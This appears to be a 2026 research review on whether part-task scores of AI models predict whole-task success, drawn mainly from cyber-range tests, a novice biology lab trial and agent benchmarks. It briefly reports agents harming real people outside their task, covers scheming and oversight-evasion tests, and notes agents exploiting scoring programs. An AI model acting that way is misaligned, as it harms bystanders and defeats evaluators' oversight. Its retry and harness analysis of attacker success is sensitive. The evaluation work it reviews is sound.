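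Research projects depend heavily on this kind of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they illustrate that a list of engineering steps does not cover everything a research project needs.

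### Do gaps shrink as models improve?

Whole-task performance has improved. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a test of planning trips under many constraints, in which GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6 percent of the time, although it met single constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10 percent, and the best combination of such a model with outside checking programs reached about 65 percent. The models could have improved at the parts or at combining them, or the checking programs could have caught their mistakes.

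The percentage-point gap between predicted and actual success is a poor measure of how well a model combines the parts, because a weak model has no room for a large gap. In Huang and colleagues' robot tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores on the parts predicted success in 1 percent of combined episodes, and it succeeded in none. Its gap was 1 point, compared with 8.5 for the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek was better at combining the parts.

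Suppose a task has five parts and an untested joining step that works 60 percent of the time. As the parts improve and the joining step stays the same, the gap in points grows:

| Success rate of each part | Predicted | Observed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 2% | −1 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | −24 |
| 99% | 95% | 57% | −38 |

The ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate is 0.6 in every row, which correctly shows that success at joining the parts has not changed. For GPT-6 Astra, the ratio is also about 0.6 overall, but it is 0.9 on the easy tasks and 0.2 on the hard ones. A trend in the ratio therefore means little unless the tasks stay the same.

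Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of models on fixed tasks. They tested finding a hidden object, approaching a visible one and clicking on the right one separately, and then tested combinations. Multiplying the separate scores gives these predictions:

| Model | Approach and operate: predicted | Observed | Find, approach and operate: predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
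| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 37% | 17% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 50% | 54% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 62% | 35% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 46% | 31% | 23% | 7% |

Seven of the ten models in the main comparison did better than predicted on the shorter combination, but all ten did worse than predicted on the longer one. The two Qwen models are successive versions of the same size, so comparing them is the closest thing to a test of whether this shortfall shrinks from one generation to the next. The newer model was much better at approaching objects, but it did no better on the longer combination, and its shortfall there was larger. With 125 episodes per test, that increase could be due to chance. The predictions are also approximate because the step limits differed.

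None of these studies ran several generations of a model on the same parts and whole for this purpose, so they can't establish whether gaps shrink with capability. The more cautious reading is that the strongest models of 2026 show little gap on short tasks and a larger one on long tasks. If that is right, the gap may shift to longer tasks as models improve before it closes.

As a model improves on the parts, accumulated errors cause fewer failures on the whole task, so a high failure rate on the whole points to other causes. Suppose a model succeeds 99 percent of the time on each of ten parts but 50 percent of the time on the whole. The product rule predicts about 90 percent, so accumulated errors account for only about 10 of the 50 points of failure. An assessor would have to look for the causes of the other 40 in the connections between parts, the steps the part tests left out, and the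 inputs those tests supplied.

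## AI assessments of harmful capability: part scores beside end-to-end results

Few harmful activities allow a fair test of the whole task, but hacking almost does. An assessor can build a private network, tell a model to take control of it, and compare the result with the same model's scores on separate security exercises. Nobody can safely run an equivalent test for a biological weapon, so the best evidence comes from a trial in which novices did permitted laboratory work with advice from AI models.

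### Security exercises and simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, runs both kinds of cybersecurity test. In isolated exercises, a model must find and exploit a weakness in one self-contained system. The longest of these exercises would take a human expert about 12 hours. In a *cyber range*, a simulated network of many computers, the model must carry out a whole attack and build on what it gained in earlier steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

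Before April 2025, no model could do AISI's expert-level exercises. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

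An assessor who had only the 73 percent figure and treated it as the success rate for each of the 32 steps would have predicted 0.73³², or about one complete run in 24,000. The model actually completed three runs in ten, which corresponds to about 96 percent per step. Most steps in the network were evidently easier than an expert-level exercise, and the model could try again when something failed. Multiplying part scores would have led the assessor to dismiss an attack that the model could already carry out.

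Over 32 steps, small improvements matter a great deal. Raising the success rate per step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent doubles the rate of complete runs from 30 to 60 percent. This helps explain why models can make only partial progress for a long time and then start finishing quickly:

| AISI's report | Simulated network | Complete runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
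| April 2026 | Cooling Tower, with industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, none |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, with stronger security | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

Chance could explain the difference between 3 and 6 runs in ten, but not the results on Zero Energy. AISI did not plant a route into this network, so the models had to find one (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). An assessor who had counted only complete runs would have seen a jump from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to total success for GPT-6 Astra.

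Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats: AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, no human defenders were watching, and the software lacked recent security updates. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, a step the designers had meant to require. This end-to-end test therefore still left out part of the task, much as Starliner's testers could hide its clock error by supplying the correct starting time.

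### How far ahead the exercises ran

In cybersecurity, AI models succeeded on the parts before the whole. About a year passed between the first success on an expert-level exercise and the first complete run of The Last Ones. The lag is shorter when counted from high scores on hard tasks. According to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security company Irregular, leading models scored near zero on the company's hard isolated tasks until mid-2025, then reached about 60 percent by late autumn. AISI first reported a complete run roughly five months later, though this figure is only rough because Irregular and AISI used different tasks.

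These lags apply to a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy took about eight months longer, partly because AISI had to build it. A real company's network might take longer still, and nobody can tell from the exercise scores how much longer.

By May 2026, the exercises had a different problem, because scores could hardly rise any further. AISI had six exercises that would take an expert more than eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even with a tight limit on how much text the models could process. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Results on networks, however, went on improving until December.

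Saturated tests can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview looked similar on several nearly saturated benchmarks, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits (working ways to break in through a software flaw). Benchmark scores had earlier been ahead of performance on the whole task, but they now gave almost no information about further progress on it.

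### Good at exercises, weaker on networks

Some models also ranked too high on the exercises. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with models that only their developers can run.

| Open-weight model | Similar to, on isolated exercises | Progress on The Last Ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
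| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Anyone using the exercises to estimate how far GLM-5.2 trailed the best models would have underestimated the time left to prepare by about three months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few ranges but dozens of exercises. Still, both models trailed further behind on the network than on the exercises, as one would expect if they lacked something the exercises don't test.

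Whether a model fails on a network also depends on its setup. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that the consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. AISI and Irregular found in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that allowing a model to process more text can also raise its scores. A determined attacker can make both changes, so a model that fails an end-to-end test in one setup may pass it in another.

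End-to-end testing in this field faces bigger obstacles than the cost of running the model. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, excluding the work of building the network. Realistic tests can also cause harm. In an incident AISI reported in August 2026, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

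### "Could not do the step" and "never reached the step"

In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model could not attack such equipment. The newer version completed the range in the next report, although this doesn't prove that the April version could have handled the industrial part.

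AISI had the same difficulty with GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps on The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record of the model's progress whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for separating such explanations. Its main task was meant to measure whether a model could hold on to information and use it later. An agent had to find a certain value in a small simulated network, carry out 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions, and then use the value to finish. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in only 6 of 15 runs, and finished 5 of those. It failed the other nine runs without ever finding the value, so those failures are not evidence of poor memory, although the overall score of 5 out of 15 could suggest it.

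In the records, the model appeared to be trying the wrong kind of connection at the start. To test this, Shao and colleagues reran the version with 8 intermediate actions under two conditions. In one, the agent received a short message explaining which services used which kind of connection, and in the other, an irrelevant message of the same length. The useful message raised the share of runs that found the value from 66 to 95 percent, and the share that finished from 64 to 94 percent. Because the conditions were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the early obstacle caused many of the failures.

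They then repeated the experiment, without changing anything, on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. These are the results with the irrelevant message:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the value | 57 of 87 (66%) | 90 of 91 (99%) |
| Finished, among runs that found it | 56 of 57 (98%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |
| Finished, among all runs | 56 of 87 (64%) | 40 of 91 (44%) |

The last row is the product of the two above it:

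*P*(finish) = *P*(reach the step) × *P*(finish, given that the agent reached it)

A part test that gave the agent the value would measure something close to the middle row. Such a test would have greatly overstated how well Gemini 2.5 Flash did the whole task, but it would have predicted Gemini 3.7 Flash's result almost exactly. An assessor who had checked the part test against one model could not have assumed that it would work as well for another.

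The useful message even made the newer model's results worse, as only 79 percent of runs found the value after receiving it. Shao and colleagues did not establish why, or why Gemini 3.7 Flash failed so often in the later stages. They built these tasks to isolate particular failures, so the percentages are weak evidence about real attacks.

The distinction matters most when a person and a model work together. If a model fails because it never reaches the dangerous step, a person who helps it past the obstacle may raise its success rate to the figure in the middle row. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one short message was enough. An assessor who wants to know what a model could contribute to an attack therefore needs both figures and should start some test runs after the point where the model usually gets stuck.

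### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By mid-2025, the best models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped beginners do laboratory work.

Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks with no human guidance. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use. The staff who judged the results did not know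 which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with models having cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore falls well short of showing that there was no difference.

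The success rates on the separate tasks also allow a check of the product rule:

| | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| All three, by the product rule | 2% | 1% |
| All three, observed | 5% | 7% |

Both groups did better than the rule predicts, partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus, so the two successes were not independent. Allowing for this raises the predictions only to about 3 and 2 percent. The rest of the difference may arise because the same capable people tended to succeed at everything, though with nine finishers in all, chance could explain some of it.

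The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was significant in the full group. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, this difference in success rates was significant (80 against 62 percent). In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

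They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. Counting only completed tasks would have hidden most of this difference. But participants who got further did not necessarily finish, and for assembling DNA the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

### What the trial measured

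The trial was closer to real work than any written test, but it was not end-to-end. The organisers provided a laboratory, materials and the DNA for the virus task, so participants did not have to rely on DNA they had assembled themselves. "Completing the core tasks" meant passing three part-task tests. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not join the steps into one workflow and that some tasks were simpler than the real ones.

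The difference between the written tests and the trial does not measure a composition gap either, because the two differed in too many other ways. In the written tests, a model answered precise questions that experts had written. In the laboratory, beginners had to work out what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong, and carry out the advice by hand. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. People who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells, which suggests that access was not the only thing holding them back.

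In biology, part scores suggested more practical help than Hong and colleagues could detect in the summer of 2025. Their trial doesn't show how long that gap lasted. It tested people assisted by a particular set of models, most of them released before July 2025, and not models acting alone or directing laboratory machines. Later models are stronger, and people have had more practice with them. Anthropic's 2026 view that several of its models could help people make known weapons is a safety judgement, and doesn't establish when practical help caught up with test scores.

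### How developers reason from part tests

Some developers have argued that a model is safe because it fails part tests. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes this argument about scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who deploy it. The paper uses five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it can reason about itself and its situation. It argues that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the leading models tested reached a worrying level.

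The unstated premise is that any model capable of the harm would pass the tests. This is true only if every route to the harm requires the tested abilities and the tests are no harder than the matching steps in reality. A test can be harder than the step whose name it shares. AISI's expert-level exercises were harder than most steps of its network, and some of Roll and colleagues' geometry pupils solved the whole problem after failing one of its parts. The argument also assumes that testers get the model's best performance, and an inexpensive harness was enough to change Booz Allen's results.

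Phuong and colleagues' argument would be stronger if they could show that each test was easier than the real step, because a model that fails the easier version will probably fail the harder one too. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to the models they tested. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic made the opposite judgement about Claude Opus 4, also in 2025, applying stricter safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help with biological weapons. The unstated assumption is that the tests would have reassured Anthropic if the model had been harmless. If harmless and dangerous models both score highly, Anthropic will be unable to rule out serious help from any new model, and the tests will no longer help it decide which models need the safeguards. The judgement also depends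 on the assumption that restricting a harmless model does less harm than releasing a dangerous one, which is easier to defend for a weapon that could kill many people than for most other misuse.

Hong and colleagues' trial is a partial check on this judgement, because the models available to participants included Claude Opus 4. The trial found no significant benefit, but its confidence interval reaches 2.62, so it does not rule out serious help. Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule out such help, so the result does not show that the company was too cautious. If about 7 percent of people finish without a model, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had, and developers would probably have replaced the tested models by the time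 such a trial finished.

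## Whether the human and engineering findings carry over to AI

An assessor who has only part scores for an AI model might want to correct them using what other fields have learned. That works only if the findings from those fields point the same way and their causes are also at work in AI models. The kinds of evidence differ in what they measured and in how researchers came by their cases:

| Kind of evidence | The whole compared with its parts | Source of the cases |
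| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | Better or worse, depending on inputs and on how failures cluster | None needed |
| Training experiments | No rates, but separate practice costs most when people must do the parts at once | Chosen in advance |
| Prediction studies | Worse in algebra, better in geometry | Chosen in advance |
| Fault surveys | No rates, but 20 to 49 percent of recorded faults lay between parts | Only faults that somebody found |
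| Accident reports | No rates, but many parts had passed their tests | Mostly failures |
| Experiments on AI systems | Similar on some short tasks, worse on many long ones, occasionally better | Chosen in advance |

The human and engineering studies mostly find the same causes of failure when parts are combined. A part can fail because the rest of the system gives it an input that its test never included, as happened to the landing software on Mars Polar Lander and to the robot that stopped where it could see an object but not reach it. The whole task can also require a step that the separate tests left out. Algebra pupils who could write both halves of an expression, for example, often could not join them. Performance also drops when parts compete for attention or time, as when men doing arithmetic were slow to notice warning lights.

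There is less agreement about how large the gap is. Accident reports suggest large gaps, while several controlled experiments found small ones or none. Selection explains some of this difference, because accident reports cover only cases where something went wrong. But the controlled experiments may understate the gap, because most used short tasks.

The combined effect of several difficulties can also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with four kinds of hazard planted in their surroundings. The drops in pass rate from each hazard alone added up to 67.3 points, but all four together lowered it by 38.2 points, apparently because they often caused failures on the same tasks. But 18.9 percent of the types of failure in the combined runs appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. An assessor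 who tested each hazard alone and added up the effects would have expected too many failures and missed some types.

### When multiplying works

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of real software projects. Each agent had to build on its own earlier code without being told whether that code worked. The agents completed 95 percent of requests given one at a time, so the product rule predicts that they would complete 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, of chains. They got through 39 percent of chains without failing a request or breaking earlier work, which is close to the prediction. But 51 percent of chains ended with a project that passed every test, because agents sometimes fixed their earlier mistakes.

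Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern with older models on ten multi-step tasks. They tested a method, proposed by other researchers, that estimates rare dangerous abilities by starting the model at each step in turn and multiplying the success rates. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each step 100 times. When success required solving every step in the prescribed order, the true rate fell outside the forecast's margin of error for one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the margin for seven tasks, and the forecasts were consistently too low. Models had reached the answer by routes other than the prescribed steps.

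In both experiments, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps predicted success on the whole task when the scorer required every step, but it gave too low a figure when the scorer counted only the result, as an assessor of harmful capability would.

Some researchers expect the opposite error, that multiplying the scores for each stage overstates success on the whole task. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether agents choose the right skill and then use it within bounds. It multiplies the two scores and calls the product an optimistic upper bound, because a bad choice at the first stage can cause further mistakes at the second. Such mistakes can happen, but the product is not an upper bound, because the true rate can be higher if the same requests tend to succeed at both stages.

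The philosopher Toby Ord applied the product rule to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete 6 percent of four-hour tasks. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this assumption after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve:

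success rate = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the task's length and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord originally assumed *k* = 1, but Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6, which gives a 20 percent chance of success on the four-hour tasks.

Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that the success curve can't show this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same shape. Either way, a forecast that assumes one constant failure rate will underestimate how often agents succeed at long tasks.

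### The argument by analogy

An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they share a further feature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains. Applied to part tests, it might run:

1. People and engineered systems whose parts have passed separate tests often do worse on the whole than the part results suggest.
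2. They do worse because the part tests left out something that the whole requires, such as joining the parts, coping with imperfect inputs, or dividing attention and time.
3. Part tests of AI models leave out the same things.
4. Nothing about AI models, or about the people who might misuse them, makes up for the omission.
5. Therefore, part scores overstate harmful AI capability.

According to the philosopher Mary Hesse, an argument by analogy needs a causal link between the known similarities and the inferred one, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that link. Premise 2 supplies the link, and premise 4 is the claim that the cases do not differ in this way.

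Premise 1 holds only for some tasks. Geometry pupils did better on whole problems than on the separate steps, and some solved a problem after failing one of its steps. The evidence for "often" comes mainly from fault surveys and accident reports, which can't show how frequently something happens.

Premise 2 has better support, because experimenters have removed a suspected cause of failure and seen performance on the whole task improve. Algebra pupils got better at word problems after an hour of practice combining expressions. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, a request failed about twice as often when the code it built on was broken. After an outside message led the agent to repair a mistake, that mistake no longer hurt later requests.

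Some causes of poor performance in people don't apply to models. A person doing sums can't also watch a light, but a developer can give each part of a job to a separate copy of a model. Models still have trouble with long jobs. For example, agents analysing fruit-fly videos did some stages worse when they also had to do the rest. But undetected mistakes still accumulated when Cuadron and Gupta started a fresh conversation for every request, so models can evidently perform much worse without anything like divided attention.

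Premise 3 is largely true, and part tests may leave out even more for models than for people. A model may have seen the test questions and answers in its training data. Agents can also find the answers during the test or exploit the scoring program, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). Text tests also leave out physical work. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI judged that many questions in one widely used set resemble a science quiz more than real tasks. In the laboratory trial, help from models that did well on written tests made no significant difference to how many novices finished. People disagree about how much the need for hands-on skills protects against harm. In a discussion of *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, one side says that these skills often take months to learn from experienced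 scientists, while the other considers this very weak protection because many people with science degrees already have them.

Premise 4 is the weakest. Højmark and colleagues' models got around steps they were supposed to take, and a person can do a step that the model can't. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares a harmful project to a ladder on which each actor already has some rungs. An expert may lack only a step that the model can do, in which case the model's failures on other steps wouldn't stop the project. Models also improve quickly. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview beat AISI's industrial network a month after the older version had failed.

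The findings support a narrower conclusion, that on a long task a typical part score will often overstate how frequently a model finishes alone, on one try, with nobody checking its work. The choice of forecast still matters, since the programming agents' whole-task score of 51 percent was far below their part score of 95 percent but above the 36 percent predicted by the product rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for errors in both directions: a strong reasoning score does not establish that a model can carry out a plan, but several moderate abilities may be enough in combination.

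### One success in twenty tries

Engineers usually need a system to work nearly every time, while one success may be enough for harm. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 5 percent chance per try gives 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, over 20 tries.

The two standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same model. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight tries at each of 25 harmless banking tasks. Gemini succeeded at least once on 19 tasks, but didn't succeed all eight times on any of them. A bank would consider that unreliable, but it would be enough for someone who needed only one success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adopts the engineers' standard and treats reliability as separate from capability. Because an unreliable model can still be capable of harm, an assessor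 shouldn't take unreliability as a sign of safety.

The 64 percent is too high if the tries tend to fail together. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the average success rate was 51 percent, so eight independent tries would have produced at least one success 99.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.49⁸). The actual figure was 71 percent, because the agents kept failing on the same chains. Zhao cites a similar finding about METR's tests, in which 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs contained only successes or only failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

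Retrying within one conversation can be worse still, because the agent sees its earlier attempts. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) examines a coding agent that solved 76.1 percent of problems on one try and 81.2 percent within three. It would have solved 98.6 percent within three if its attempts had been independent. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that seeing a failed action makes small models more likely to repeat it.

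*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough way to adjust the sum. If the results of any two tries have correlation ρ, then *n* tries are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 tries are worth about 4, and the chance of a success falls from 64 to 19 percent. An attacker can reduce the correlation by changing the model or the instructions between tries.

Repeated tries also help less when cost limits their number. Someone who can afford only three has a 14 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If half of all failures led to arrest, the chance of ever succeeding would stay below 10 percent however many tries the person planned, since its upper limit is 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.5). And if nobody can tell which of the 20 results works and only one can be used, the chance is back at 5 percent.

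The sum can also be too low, because the attacker may keep some progress after a failure. Suppose a task has four steps, each attempt at a step succeeds 10 percent of the time, and the attacker can make 100 attempts in all. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the attacker needs four successes in a row, and the chance of finishing is about 0.9 percent. If the attacker keeps all progress, any four successes are enough, and the chance is about 99 percent.

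Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, applied this reasoning to a published test in which two models had each failed all ten runs at each of four steps. They calculated, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the risk of completing the task would stay below 1 percent for up to 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if failures erase none. Both figures assume that the agent has no other route, does not improve between attempts, and does as well from a prepared start as from a state it reached by itself.

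### Researchers who use or dispute the precedents

Several researchers apply engineers' lessons directly to AI. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and organisations, and that AI researchers wrongly treat it as the reliability of the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly describes safety as emerging from how systems fit together. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, also wants to adapt system safety methods, but warns that many techniques that give engineers confidence, including comprehensive testing, do not carry over to machine learning.

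Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety arguments rely on fixed specifications and well-understood components. AI developers, however, discover a model's abilities only after training it, and the model's behaviour changes with prompts and updates. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) cites Koopman's related argument that machine learning is too probabilistic for the usual process of checking components and then integrating them.

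These are good reasons not to certify a model from part-task scores, but they don't support the claim that those scores overstate harmful capability. A model with abilities nobody specified could just as easily do more than its scores suggest.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a test calibrated on people loses its meaning and predictive value when a language model takes it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) agrees that human tests don't transfer straightforwardly to AI, but says careful experts could design tests valid for both. The objection is strong when a score on an intelligence test is used to predict what a model will do, but weaker when a test samples a step of the task itself, because that score doesn't have to measure a human trait.

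SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends part tests on the grounds that they are much cheaper and easier to repeat than laboratory trials, give better evidence than arguing from first principles, and can help rule abilities out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of capability but can't set an upper limit. Both positions need qualifying, because passing a part test sets a lower limit only on the model's ability at that part, and failing one helps rule out the whole task only if the model has to do that step itself.

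Part tests also become outdated. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test items no longer give assessors any information, although some hard ones still distinguish between models.

### Correcting a forecast with a few complete runs

An assessor could combine part-task and whole-task tests. Suppose a nature club wants to know whether a model can turn volunteers' records into an annual report on butterflies. The records won't be complete until December, so the club can test the parts on samples but can't yet run the whole job. As a substitute, it can run the whole job on last year's bird records.

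| Part | Birds | Butterflies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge the records | 95% | 95% |
| Correct the errors | 90% | 85% |
| Calculate the trends | 90% | 90% |
| Draw the maps | 90% | 80% |
| Write the text | 95% | 95% |
| All five, by the product rule | 66% | 55% |

The club runs the bird job 20 times, and the model produces an acceptable report in 8 runs, or 40 percent. The correction is therefore 0.40 / 0.66 = 0.61, and the forecast for butterflies becomes 0.61 × 0.55, or 34 percent. With only 20 runs, the true rate for birds could be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent, so the corrected forecast could be from 16 to 54 percent, a wide range that still just excludes the uncorrected 55 percent.

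If the club had set a pass mark of 80 percent, the model would have passed every butterfly part. The club would then have inferred from this success that the model can write the report, which it does only about one time in three. If the club can recognise a good report and allows three independent tries, the chance of getting at least one rises to 71 percent.

Suppose the model had instead failed all ten tests of drawing butterfly maps with the club's usual program. The product rule would give zero. But ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent, and the model might succeed with a different program. The club's secretary could also draw the maps in an evening. If the secretary did, the other four parts would give 69 percent by the product rule and 42 percent after the correction, so the model would be more useful to the club than one that drew its own maps 80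 percent of the time.

The correction assumes that bird and butterfly reports go wrong for the same reasons, and it may not suit a longer job. If the loss came from the four joins between the five parts, each join worked about 88 percent of the time, and a ten-part job, with nine joins, would need a correction of about 0.33. The club should also note where each failed run stopped, as Shao and colleagues did.

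The correction also goes out of date when the model changes. Suppose the next version scores 97 percent on every butterfly part. The product rule gives 86 percent, and the old correction would reduce this to 52 percent. But if the new version has also learned to check each file before using it, it might complete 18 of 20 bird reports, and the old correction would badly underestimate its success rate.

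An end-to-end result can soon be out of date, even if how well a model joins the parts doesn't change. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39 percent of the chains and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67 percent. The club would therefore have to repeat the bird runs whenever the model, its tools or its instructions changed.
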